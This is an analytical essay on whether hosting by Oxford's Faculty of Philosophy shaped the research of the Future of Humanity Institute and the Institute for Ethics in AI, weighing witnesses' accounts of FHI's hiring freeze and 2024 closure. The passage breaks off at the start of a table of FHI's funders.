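# Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as Host of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Institute for Ethics in AI

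## The two institutes, their host faculty and the claim to be tested

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy has hosted two research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Institute for Ethics in AI (the Ethics Institute). FHI worked from 2005 to 2024 on threats to humanity's survival and on advanced artificial intelligence. The Ethics Institute opened in 2021 and works on the moral and political questions that AI raises. Economists, lawyers, computer scientists and political scientists also work on both subjects. A philosophy department might draw an institute towards abstract, long-term and normative questions and away from empirical work on AI policy. But the founders may have wanted to study such questions from the start, in which case the host explains little about the institutes' focus.

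### How an institute sits inside an Oxford faculty

Oxford has four academic divisions. According to the University of Oxford's *How we are run*, the Humanities Division has nine faculties, including Philosophy. Each division has a full-time head and a board. Faculty boards report to the divisional board, according to the University of Oxford's *Organisational structure*. The colleges are separate from this structure and govern themselves. A researcher may hold a college fellowship as well as a University post, but no college ran either institute.

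An institute inside a faculty has its own name, director and money, but not its own personnel office. The University of Oxford's *Early Career Research Fellow in Philosophy/Ethics in AI (AI and Theoretical Philosophy)*, a job description for a three-year post from October 2025, shows the usual pattern. The department is the Faculty of Philosophy, the fellow reports to the director of the Ethics Institute, and the Faculty's office answers questions about the job. It also describes the institute as "administratively located" in the Faculty, which has more than 150 academics, about 60 of them in permanent posts.

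Final authority over a post depends on its type. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 3 of 2004* (2004), divisional boards are responsible for employing academic staff, and departments for employing "academic-related and support staff". Neither category explicitly includes the fixed-term researchers on whom both institutes relied. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), a divisional board also approves its faculties' academic appointments and oversees their budgets, space and fundraising, while the faculties are responsible for day-to-day staffing and spending within the budgets it delegates to them. Philosophy has two of the 21 regular seats on the Humanities Board. Former FHI staff say that "the Faculty" stopped them hiring, but it is unclear from the regulations how far the Division above it was involved in that decision.

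Grants follow a similar path. Research Services, a central office, handles applications with the department, and a second central team opens the account once a funder has agreed, according to the University of Oxford's *Research Accounts*. The finance office asks for a signed deed of gift for a donation, and for any departmental account it asks for approval from someone with delegated authority in the department, as the University of Oxford's *Departmental Projects* explains. Even applications to an internal research fund need a faculty's approval before Oxford's Humanities Division will look at them, under the Division's *John Fell Fund Guidance Notes*. An institute with a willing donor and director therefore still needs the Faculty's approval and its administrators' time.

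The Oxford Martin School (at first the James Martin 21st Century School) is a funder within the University but outside this hierarchy, and it pays for research across departments. Adlen (2019), in *The Oxford Martin School*, counted more than 60 programmes and over £70 million raised and invested since the School began. Under the terms in the School's *Research funding* (2024), a programme may run for one to five years and receive up to £1 million. Its directors must already hold a permanent contract, or a senior fellowship that outlasts the project, and they usually come from more than one department. The School's management committee draws up the shortlist, and applicants must explain how policymakers or practitioners will use the results.

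Those terms date from almost two decades after the School first funded FHI, and the early ones may have been looser. But the School wanted practical results early on. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the School, then headed by Ian Goldin, wanted an answer to the "so what?" question of how research could change the world. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the year direct funding ended. Until then, FHI had both a home in a philosophy faculty and a funder that pressed for policy relevance, so any influence of the faculty has to be separated from the funder's.

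### The two institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, at first for three years. According to its website that October, it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Bostrom hired philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. In its first years FHI did much of its work on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs or technology to improve healthy people. AI became a main topic from about 2011. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started an AI governance programme, which grew into FHI's largest team and left the University in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By Sandberg's count FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. It closed on 16 April 2024, four years into a freeze on hiring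 and fundraising.

The Ethics Institute began with a gift from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman, which the University announced in June 2019. It opened in February 2021 with a panel discussion on AI and democratic culture. Its *About the Institute* page says that philosophers made a major contribution to medical ethics 40 years ago and that the institute hopes to do the same for AI. The page promises research across philosophy, law, social science and computer science, "anchored in philosophy and humane learning". *Institute for Ethics in AI*, a page of the Faculty of Philosophy, names human rights and democracy as the two foundations of the work. John Tasioulas was the first director, and Edward Harcourt now holds the post.

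### Existential risk, longtermism, governance and two kinds of question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Under this definition, a war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered, while a permanent worldwide tyranny might count even if it killed no one. Longtermism is the moral view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key priority. Concern about existential risk often accompanies longtermism, but a person can care about extinction purely for the sake of people alive today, and a longtermist can care about slow changes in values or institutions that threaten nobody's survival.

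AI governance is the study and design of the laws, institutions and norms that steer how AI is built and used. It includes both normative questions, which are about what ought to be done or valued, and empirical ones. One normative question is whether a court should rely on a program that predicts reoffending better than judges do but cannot explain its predictions. Facts about error rates bear on this question, but no survey can settle it. An empirical question is when AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at most tasks, which can be answered by surveying a sample of them. Below, "empirical policy work" means research that gathers data on how AI developers, publics or governments behave, as well as research that designs and assesses concrete rules. Including the second kind stretches the word "empirical" somewhat, but critics who call an institute too philosophical usually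 have both kinds in mind.

### Three claims in one

The idea that being based in a philosophy faculty shaped the institutes' research contains at least three claims: that the host favoured abstract questions over concrete ones, distant questions over near ones, and normative questions over empirical ones. The research does not fit all three neatly, though they are easy to conflate because they all match the stereotype of a philosopher.

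Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI experts a version of the survey question above for a 2018 paper, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists among the key papers on its website. The work is empirical and its subject is distant. For another paper on the list, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to put an upper bound on the yearly chance that natural hazards wipe out humanity. That work is also empirical, and far from anything a ministry could act on next year. Human rights, one of the Ethics Institute's two foundations, is a normative subject with plenty of near and concrete cases. An institute could therefore score high on one scale and low on another, and we can infer almost nothing about whether FHI neglected data from evidence that it looked far ahead.

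The word "favoured" also implies that the same directors, with the same money, would have studied a different mix of questions in a department of politics or computer science, or outside a university altogether. This was never tested directly, so the case has to rest on indirect signs.

### What would show that the host was the cause

A host could shape research most directly through appointments, since people mostly keep doing what they trained to do. If appointments had this effect, philosophers should hold most of the posts, especially the senior ones, candidates from law or economics should have been rejected by appointment panels or never reached them, and research topics should match the training of the people hired. Sandberg reports some of this. In FHI's early years, the need to satisfy outside faculty members on appointment panels limited some research hires, and senior hires from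 disciplines other than philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange".

The Ethics Institute's advertisements are more mixed. The fellowship in theoretical philosophy required a doctorate in that field but did not require previous work on AI. However, the University of Oxford's *Early Career Research Fellow in Ethics in AI and Law* offered a post in the same Faculty, on the same grade, to someone with a doctorate in law, and the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Fellow* (2025) advertised a job split between Philosophy (80%) and Computer Science (20%). These are junior, fixed-term posts and Sandberg's complaint concerns senior ones, so both accounts can be right. The institute also lists a professor of law and an associate professor from the Oxford Internet Institute among its members, possibly because other departments hold their contracts.

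A host can also influence researchers after hiring them, through the kinds of work it values. FHI gave most researchers contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered an extension to about 30% of them. The rest needed another job, and future employers would read their publications. One would therefore expect junior researchers to write for philosophy journals more than senior ones did, and the whole institute to feel freer in what it wrote once it had enough money. Sandberg says that members in the early years felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and sometimes chose less relevant topics to fit in. But such papers need not be abstract, and much of FHI's work at the time concerned cognitive enhancement, a fairly near-term subject. British universities now also value research's effects outside the university.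 Both Ethics Institute fellowships list among their duties the development of impact case studies, which universities submit to the national research assessment (the Research Excellence Framework, or REF) as evidence of such effects. If anything, that duty encourages more concrete work.

The third route is the Faculty's administration. A philosopher writing alone needs a salary, a desk and a library. A team that surveys the public or works with AI companies needs research assistants at short notice, contracts with outside firms and someone to check those contracts. An office that supports the philosopher well may support the team badly without anyone intending it. In that case, large collaborative projects should suffer first or leave, and theorists working alone should survive. GovAI's exit in 2021 fits this prediction, since Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions imposed by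 the Faculty's administration. But slow administration that affected every project equally would have shrunk FHI without shifting it toward theory. Evidence of such a shift would be that policy and data work lost more people and money than theory did.

### What would show that it was not

The founders may have had their questions before they joined the Faculty. If so, the questions should appear in print before the institute existed, and the same people should still be pursuing them after leaving the Faculty. On the first point, FHI's own list includes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks and a 2003 paper on the cost of delaying technological development, both labelled as work from before FHI. Something similar may be true of the Ethics Institute. The Faculty describes the idea behind it as the belief that a serious response to AI needs grounding in philosophy and the humanities. If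 the donor and the University already believed this in 2019, the questions they wanted answered led them to choose the Faculty, not the reverse. This explanation accounts better for an opening agenda than for what happened to it over 19 years.

Another possibility is that the funders chose the topics. In that case topics should change when the money changes, grant agreements should name the topics, and the same funders should be paying for similar work in quite different settings. FHI has two clear examples. The European Union funded its first major project, on human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers who all rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together, research that Sandberg calls useful but "not a natural fit". In both cases the funders led FHI to work on nearer and more concrete problems than its members would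 have picked. Critics of basing FHI in a philosophy faculty complain of the opposite, so funding may explain particular projects without explaining any general lean towards abstraction.

These explanations can all be partly true. The clearest way to separate them is to compare the two institutes, because they share a host but differ in founder, donor and decade. If the host was the main cause, their research should be similar in the respects the claim describes. If the founders or funders were the main cause, the research should differ roughly as they did. Two cases make a weak test, and a founder who wanted to study abstract questions might also have chosen the Faculty because it would tolerate them.

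### The argument that departments narrow philosophy

The suspicion about Oxford reflects a more general argument about academic philosophy. Frodeman and Briggle (2016), two philosophers at the University of North Texas, blame the modern research university in their New York Times essay *When Philosophy Lost its Way*. In the late nineteenth century the natural and social sciences took over the study of nature and society, and philosophy became one department among many. To hold its place it needed "its own discrete domain, its own arcane language, its own standards of success" (quoted in Purdy, 2020, *Has Philosophy Lost Its Way?*). On this view, philosophers then turned to specialised concerns and gave up the older aim of helping people to live well. Frodeman and Briggle's remedy is "field philosophy", which they described in an earlier essay as "context-driven, problem-focused, and interdisciplinary"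 (quoted in Daily Nous, *The Philosophy of Philosophical Institutions*). Howard (2017), reviewing their book *Socrates Tenured*, notes that the diagnosis fits English-speaking philosophy better than continental European philosophy. Oxford is one of the most central departments in the English-speaking tradition.

The argument supports only part of the claim about the two institutes. It gives a reason to expect specialised, abstract work written for other philosophers, but not work on the far future, which philosophy departments have not traditionally rewarded. *Socrates Tenured* names Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as one of the institutions on the margins of the university that do the broad public thinking academic philosophers have mostly abandoned. Sandberg calls that centre FHI's sibling, and FHI did much the same kind of thinking for 19 years inside a philosophy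 faculty. Either the Faculty narrowed FHI's work less than Frodeman and Briggle would predict, or FHI was on the Faculty's margins too.

Bowman (2016), a philosopher at Providence College, rejects the argument's premises. He argues that practical engagement with public affairs was not a defining feature of philosophy before it moved into departments, and that philosophers have not abandoned it since. He adds that if philosophy really has become sterile and isolated, there is no reason to think philosophers have anything useful to bring to practical affairs. Soames (2016), in *Philosophy's True Home*, also disputes the history and, according to Purdy's summary, holds that philosophers still contribute to the sciences, law and politics. Medical ethics, the Ethics Institute's chosen model, is a decent example in their favour.

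Bowman's reply seems strong against the sweeping version of the claim, that departments ruined philosophy. It is much weaker against the modest version, that a department's habits of hiring and esteem shift the mix of questions at the margin. The claim about Oxford needs only the modest version. On the other side, Schliesser (2017), in *Nothing Much for Philosophers*, objects that field philosophy discards philosophical methods and ends up closer to "public interest consulting". Some of what looks like narrowing may be a department protecting what it does well.

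### The available evidence

Participants' accounts are the most detailed source but also the most one-sided, since they come mostly from former FHI staff and the University has said little in public. Sandberg himself warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Records of money and appointments are drier and in some ways more trustworthy, but they are also incomplete. Job advertisements show whom the Faculty wanted but not whom it turned away, and there is no record in the regulations of how anyone used the powers they describe.

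Anyone can read and sort the research, but sorting it takes judgement, and FHI selected its own list of key papers. The Faculty's REF submissions have a different slant, because the Faculty chose them for an assessment that affected its public funding. They are good evidence of what the Faculty thought would score well, but weaker evidence of what its members admired. The closest substitute for an experiment is a comparison with other Oxford institutes that stayed in the Faculty, left it or never joined. There are only a handful of these, and they differ in size, funding and leadership as well as in their relationship to the Faculty.

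## What participants and the University said about the closure

The named witnesses to FHI's closure are nearly all people who worked there. The fullest account by an outsider is the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Ough interviewed Bostrom and several colleagues, read an internal resignation letter and put detailed questions to the University, which sent him the short statement it had already released. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) adds more witnesses, including a former FHI researcher who thinks poorly of much of the institute's work, but no named member of the Faculty. Most accounts of the Faculty's side of the dispute therefore come from its opponents, and a few come from onlookers.

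### Relations before the freeze

FHI began among philosophers who liked its work. Bostrom learned from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, that the computing entrepreneur James Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Martin's gift paid for FHI's first years. The new institute shared offices in Littlegate House with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, and Sandberg writes that for a long time it "incubated inside and alongside the Centre". He says the two groups agreed that futuristic topics fell within a broad idea of practical ethics.

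Faculty staff also helped to choose FHI's first researchers. In his essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg recalls an interview in July 2005 at which he apparently impressed people with his interdisciplinary knowledge and his ability to design websites. Appointment panels may have placed limits on other hires, but this one was willing to take on a scientist with a doctorate in computational neuroscience to study questions that few philosophers worked on.

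Administrative problems began long before the freeze. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011 to help run FHI, his new colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him and met him once a month to work out how to carry out FHI's plans. Nearly everything turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been skipping or tell someone who needed to know. Its failure to do so had been creating a lot of extra work for the Faculty's office. After that, the head of administration regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and once worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

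Ó hÉigeartaigh told this story from memory after the closure, and it reflects well on him, but it is the most concrete description anyone has given of how the two offices dealt with each other. The events date from a time when FHI was fairly small, and he expects that the friction later became too entrenched to repair this way.

Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened when Timpson became chair in 2018. But FHI was also growing quickly that year. It launched the Research Scholars Programme, which paid promising young researchers to spend two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme for doctoral students. It also won a very large grant that it never managed to fully spend. This growth meant more appointments and paperwork for the Faculty's office. A stricter chair and an overloaded office would both have looked like new obstruction to FHI's staff, and the timing alone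 is not enough to tell them apart.

In 2019, FHI staff used a shared document to list things that might destroy the institute, and voted on one another's suggestions. An FHI veteran, whom Ough does not name, says that many people listed some version of "administrative headwinds" and that a hiring freeze was among the specific fears. Ough nevertheless reports that the freeze shocked FHI when it came. Bostrom now says he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when he thought new rules and procedures were obstructing FHI's work.

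### The freeze and its effects

Freezes on hiring and fundraising began in late 2020. Sandberg says that the Faculty imposed both, while Ough writes that "the university" froze hiring. The difference matters for any argument about a philosophy department's influence, since we would learn little about philosophers from a decision by the Humanities Division or the central administration. Sandberg was much closer to events, and FHI's closing statement also named the Faculty. Neither Sandberg nor the statement names the person or committee that made the decision.

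Every former member of staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were designed to throttle FHI's work. In Ough's account, none of them cites a document or conversation in which the Faculty gave that as its purpose. Sandberg attributes the large unspent portion of the big grant to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, as well as to the freezes that followed. If the office could not process appointments that FHI already had money for, even a supportive faculty would probably have paused new ones. A pause of more than three years is harder to explain this way, unless the Faculty had decided not to expand the office or had lost interest in keeping FHI.

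According to Ough, FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze. But the freeze was unusually damaging because most of FHI's researchers were on short contracts, and the institute relied on a steady flow of new arrivals to replace those who left. Sandberg writes in his essay that this high turnover "really bit us once we could not hire". The institute could shrink without the Faculty dismissing anyone, and by June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

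FHI asked its largest donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, to bypass the Faculty and press the University's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not welcome this. The Faculty already found FHI uncooperative and probably resented its use of a funder as leverage.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that he delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the University.

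The letter reached the Faculty after someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed it on. Bostrom calls it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and says it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom had done a great job of building FHI and that he had written the letter to help it improve. The letter deserves more weight than most of the testimony because Cotton-Barratt wrote it while FHI could still have been saved, rather than in hindsight, and had little to gain from criticising a director he admired.

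Also in 2021, FHI moved from Littlegate House to Trajan House, a building on the outskirts of the city that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and FHI's Toby Ord was one of its founders. The move made intellectual sense, but it took FHI away from the Uehiro Centre, its neighbour for years, and put it among organisations that, according to one of their former employees, had never interested the Faculty much. This person told Ough that the University had "a weird beef" with effective altruism that seemed to come from personal grudges. Ough gives no evidence for the grudges, and his book suggests the less personal explanation that the movement's uncompromising utilitarianism tends to annoy people.

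FHI's daily operations were also breaking down. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts over five years and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, described the institute's end as "death by a thousand paper cuts". When she left in June 2022, the Faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Sandberg says FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

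For a few months in 2022, outside money seemed set to rescue FHI. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes, and FHI staff were among the many people at Trajan House who travelled to the Bahamas to see his circle. FTX collapsed that November in a fraud that harmed the reputations of effective altruism and FHI. More money would not have lifted the freeze, since FHI already had money it could not use. At most, a new backer might have made it easier to leave the University.

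### The 1996 email and the investigation

In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, joined a discussion about offensive ways of speaking on the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds). He wrote that he liked blunt and counterintuitive statements as long as they were correct. His example was the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he believed. He denied that this meant he disliked black people, and used a racial slur to describe how most listeners would interpret the sentence. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

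Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, found the email. When Bostrom heard that it was about to appear, he published it himself with an apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter on 9 January 2023. Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email. He also said that unfair access to education, nutrition and health care produces unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability, and that the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that eugenic thinking lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one alumnus called it "insensitive".

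The University suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. When Bostrom's staff asked the University what would happen to the institute, they were told, according to Ough, that this was a matter for the director, whom they could not speak to. In August 2023 a representative of the University wrote to Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it considered his apology sincere, and he returned to his duties.

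The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before Torres found the email. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a contributor who had been consulted in a review of FHI's options and position within Oxford says that relations with the Faculty and University were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. This fits the dates, but it may not be independent evidence, because the contributor may be one of the witnesses quoted elsewhere.

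The controversy could still have affected the final decision. It took the director away for seven months when FHI most needed someone to negotiate for it, and it gave any official who might have defended the institute a reason to keep quiet. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure and the University told him it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this account. The University would have had some reason to deny a connection even if there was one, because it had cleared Bostrom only months before.

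### The rescue plans

FHI's senior staff discussed several possible solutions during these years. In one, Bostrom would have stayed in charge of research while a chief executive ran everything else. This would have addressed most of Cotton-Barratt's complaints. Ough does not say why the plan was not carried out. It would not have lifted the freeze by itself, and Bostrom would have had to give up control over matters on which, by several accounts, he held firm views.

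Another idea was to join one of the colleges, which govern themselves and so might have offered a way round the Faculty's office. Ough gives no specific reason why this plan failed either. The staff also considered leaving the University altogether, as GovAI did in 2021, but were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Bostrom's regret about not pulling the plug suggests that he now thinks staying was the wrong choice.

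FHI discussed a possible transfer with the Physics department. Staff suspect that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the move, though Ough presents this only as a suspicion. The Faculty's motive would be unclear, since letting Physics take FHI would have solved the problem if the Faculty lacked the capacity to manage it or simply disliked it. People in the Faculty might have objected to losing the grant income. They might also have warned colleagues in Physics about what they were taking on, and staff could have seen an honest warning as sabotage. Physics or the central administration might equally have decided against the transfer because of the director's suspension and the unhappy history. No one from Physics has given a public account.

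Ó hÉigeartaigh, who by then worked at Cambridge, says he was still trying to find solutions with Oxford in 2022. His efforts, the review and the talks with Physics suggest that at least some people in the University were willing to consider keeping FHI in some form after the freeze began. This is weak evidence against the idea that Oxford had decided on closure in 2020 and spent the next three years pretending otherwise.

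In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned that FHI was closing in March 2024, when a University IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough that the end came as a relief because he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out". At a farewell he organised in an Oxford pub, Ord called the closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

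### Who blames whom

In his official history, Sandberg writes that FHI underwent "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in its last years, a phrase most newspapers repeated. He argues that the institute wanted to move fast and change direction, while the organisation around it had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. The staff's favourite example was a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account.

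His essay puts the blame less firmly on one side. He compares Oxford to a coral reef, built up haphazardly over centuries and full of holes where odd fish can live. FHI was a fish that "grew too big for its hole", and to survive it had to enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. On this account, the conflict didn't require malice, and Oxford had long been a good home for FHI. The comparison also fits the dates, because the serious trouble came with FHI's growth and not with any change in its subject matter, since AI had been a major topic there since about 2011.

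Sandberg also lists FHI's own failures. It put too little effort into university politics and social ties to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. It made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the University because it misjudged how they would take a message, and he advises any successor to find friendly local people who can translate. It also kept the informal structure of a small group for too long, with too little delegation, a criticism similar to Cotton-Barratt's. Both men were loyal to FHI, which makes their criticisms of it more believable than their criticisms of Oxford.

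Bostrom concedes much less. In a statement to the *Guardian*, which the *Oxford Times* also printed, he wrote that "a pressure to conform began bearing down" and that "a death by bureaucracy" followed. He added that the Faculty housed FHI administratively even though most of FHI's research team by then were not philosophers. He told Ough that the Faculty had "a very different cultural mindset" about hiring. In his caricature, a department appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, appoints someone else to teach the same subject. FHI wanted to hire for whatever question seemed most important that year.

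One of Bostrom's remarks may also support his critics. In a tribute to FHI's administrators, reproduced in Sandberg's history, he speaks of the "discrepancy" in calibre between them and "the typical university administrators". He meant to praise people who had worked extraordinarily hard, but if University staff sensed that he thought of them this way, it can't have made them more willing to help FHI.

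Ó hÉigeartaigh puts most of the responsibility on Bostrom. When someone asked online whether Oxford's behaviour was ordinary incompetence, he replied that Bostrom's ordinary incompetence at managing the relationship was probably the largest single cause of the outcome. He later stood by the claim but said he had taken the phrase from the question and would normally have put it more gently. Ough quotes him as saying that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He says that Bostrom was stubborn about many things unrelated to intellectual independence, from fonts to expensive cups, and that FHI treated too many dealings with the Faculty as battles to be won, using up time and goodwill it later needed for more important disputes.

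He thinks the University behaved very badly at times, but he considers its bureaucracy about normal for a thousand-year-old institution with more than 10,000 employees. He also points out that Bostrom had chosen to work there and had benefited from Oxford's reputation. By the end, he says, the relationship resembled a failing marriage in which each side put the worst interpretation on everything the other did.

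Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the relationship for four years, and Sandberg calls him a very capable administrator. But he left for Cambridge years before the freeze, so his direct knowledge is mostly of the period when the relationship could still be repaired. Another former member of staff, who did the same kind of work for three and a half years, assigns the blame differently but urged readers to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously. He described the job as being caught between two grinding machines.

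Ough's smaller examples support both of them. The University criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill. None of these would justify closing an institute, but they suggest that administrators cared about rules and FHI didn't. A former colleague did call Bostrom "an extreme stickler for rules", but the remark was prompted by his obedience to the terms of his suspension.

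Carla Cremer, a former research scholar and the harshest of the insiders, told Ough that Bostrom's leadership was "autocratic" and that he overrode signs that things were going wrong. She thinks stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher but is a poor one in the head of an institute that has to navigate politics. She also thinks that much of FHI's research was of low quality, but she does not claim that the Faculty closed FHI for that reason.

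### What the University said

The University said in a brief statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided, after such consideration, to close FHI. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field", which it said researchers elsewhere in the University were likely to continue. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, has a slightly different version, in which a spokesperson calls the decision "difficult" and thanks the research team.

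Neither version gives a reason for the closure, except possibly in the word "structures". The only specific explanation comes from Bostrom, who says the University told him it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. This account is second-hand, and Bostrom is an interested party. But he had no obvious motive to invent it, since it makes the University sound less hostile than he believes it was, and it agrees with Sandberg's comment about the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring.

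Lack of capacity is also partly a choice. FHI had donors who were willing to pay for administrators as well as researchers, and the Faculty could in principle have used such money to enlarge its office. The University's rules on pay and posts may have prevented this, or the Faculty may have thought it unwise to hire permanent staff for an institute on short-term grants. It may also have decided that FHI was not worth the trouble.

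FHI's size offers some support for the University's version. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it, though he gives no headcount for either. An institute that had grown so quickly and made such unusual requests could plausibly have taken up a large share of a humanities department's administrative time.

### Where the accounts agree

Witnesses who disagree about the closure still agree on several points. Bostrom, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh all describe an administrative process that was slow and took up a great deal of FHI's time. Sandberg, Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh all say that FHI neglected its relationship with its host, and Ough found no one who thought Bostrom had spent much effort on it. No witness suggests that FHI was short of money by the time of the freeze, and nobody with direct knowledge claims that the relationship was healthy before the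 1996 email came to light.

These sources are not fully independent of one another. Sandberg wrote his history with input from colleagues, including Bostrom, and Ough relied on both men. Newspapers repeated a few phrases from the same few people, which can make "administrative headwinds" seem better attested than it is. Cherwell attributes the phrase to Bostrom, but it comes from the closing statement that Ord posted on FHI's website. Agreement among friends that Oxford was obstructive is weaker evidence than their agreement that FHI handled Oxford badly, because only the admission about FHI reflects badly on them.

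The two sides disagree mainly about how much each cause mattered and about intent. Minutes or letters recording what members of the Faculty said to each other in 2020 would probably settle whether the freeze was a punishment, a way of coping with overload or a deliberate first step towards closure. Without them, overload followed by a loss of patience is the simpler explanation because it relies only on what both sides already admit, though hostility may well have developed too.

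### Did the Faculty object to the questions FHI asked?

The detailed complaints are about hiring, paperwork, travel, contracts and spending. No named witness says that the Faculty told FHI to stop studying existential risk, AI or the far future, or restricted it because of those subjects. The pandemic forecasting project, for which FHI could not accept a grant, ran into trouble partly over employing outside software engineers, and no one reports an objection to forecasting itself.

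Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". This disagreement about what counts as good work could push people away from policy reports and towards journal articles. But Bowerman doesn't say that the Faculty rejected any particular topic, and FHI could have written journal articles about existential risk as easily as about more traditional philosophical topics. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, but this is hearsay and doesn't establish whether they disliked FHI's questions, its answers or its people.

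Bostrom's phrase "pressure to conform" is the most suggestive and also the vaguest. He could have meant conforming to a philosopher's idea of research. He went on to describe a team of mostly non-philosophers, which suggests he meant staffing and academic discipline, and his other complaints are about rules. If he had known of an attempt to steer FHI's research agenda, he would probably have mentioned it by now, since he has left the University and speaks freely about a situation he found "intolerable".

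In 2018, two years before the freeze, Bostrom wrote a poem about FHI at Oxford, which Sandberg's history reprints. It complains of a "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", but it also says that this inefficiency leaves "spaces and hiding places / for fragile weeds to bloom", and that at Oxford the institute's odd interests "are shielded from ridicule". The poem may reflect a passing mood, but it suggests that Bostrom, though already fed up with the administration, saw the University as a place that protected strange ideas.

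The closest thing to a comment from the Faculty comes from an unnamed academic with links to it, whom Ough quotes. The academic contrasted FHI's fate with the survival of similar institutes and said that FHI had been "killed by paperwork". One of those institutes was the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied the long-term future and was still open in the Faculty when FHI closed. Ough describes it as "less zany" and easier for other academics to recognise as academic work. Its survival suggests that the Faculty did not object to longtermist questions as such.

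A bias against FHI's way of working could have changed what it studied, even if no one objected to any topic. A philosopher with a secure post can keep writing during a hiring freeze, but a project that needs a new economist or a team of programmers cannot start. Participants give examples of work lost this way but don't say whether theoretical work fared better.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab inside the Faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking about a future of AI that enhances human flourishing". Ough assumes that the University designed it to replace FHI, though Oxford has not confirmed this. He notes that the lab had an entirely new staff and showed much more deference to classical philosophy. If he is right that it was a replacement, the Faculty was still happy to host work on large questions about AI, but preferred different people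 and a more traditional kind of philosophy.

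## Money, appointments and the handling of grants

FHI's staff complained far more about hiring and paperwork than about hostility to their topics. These routines can still change what an institute studies, because a team that builds forecasts needs much more hiring and paperwork than a philosopher writing a book. The record of FHI's money and appointments is incomplete, but it includes sums and dates, and some of it comes from the funders.

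### Where FHI's money came from

Most of the figures below come from Sandberg's history. The Future of Life Institute is an American charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and the European Research Council funds academic research for the EU.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
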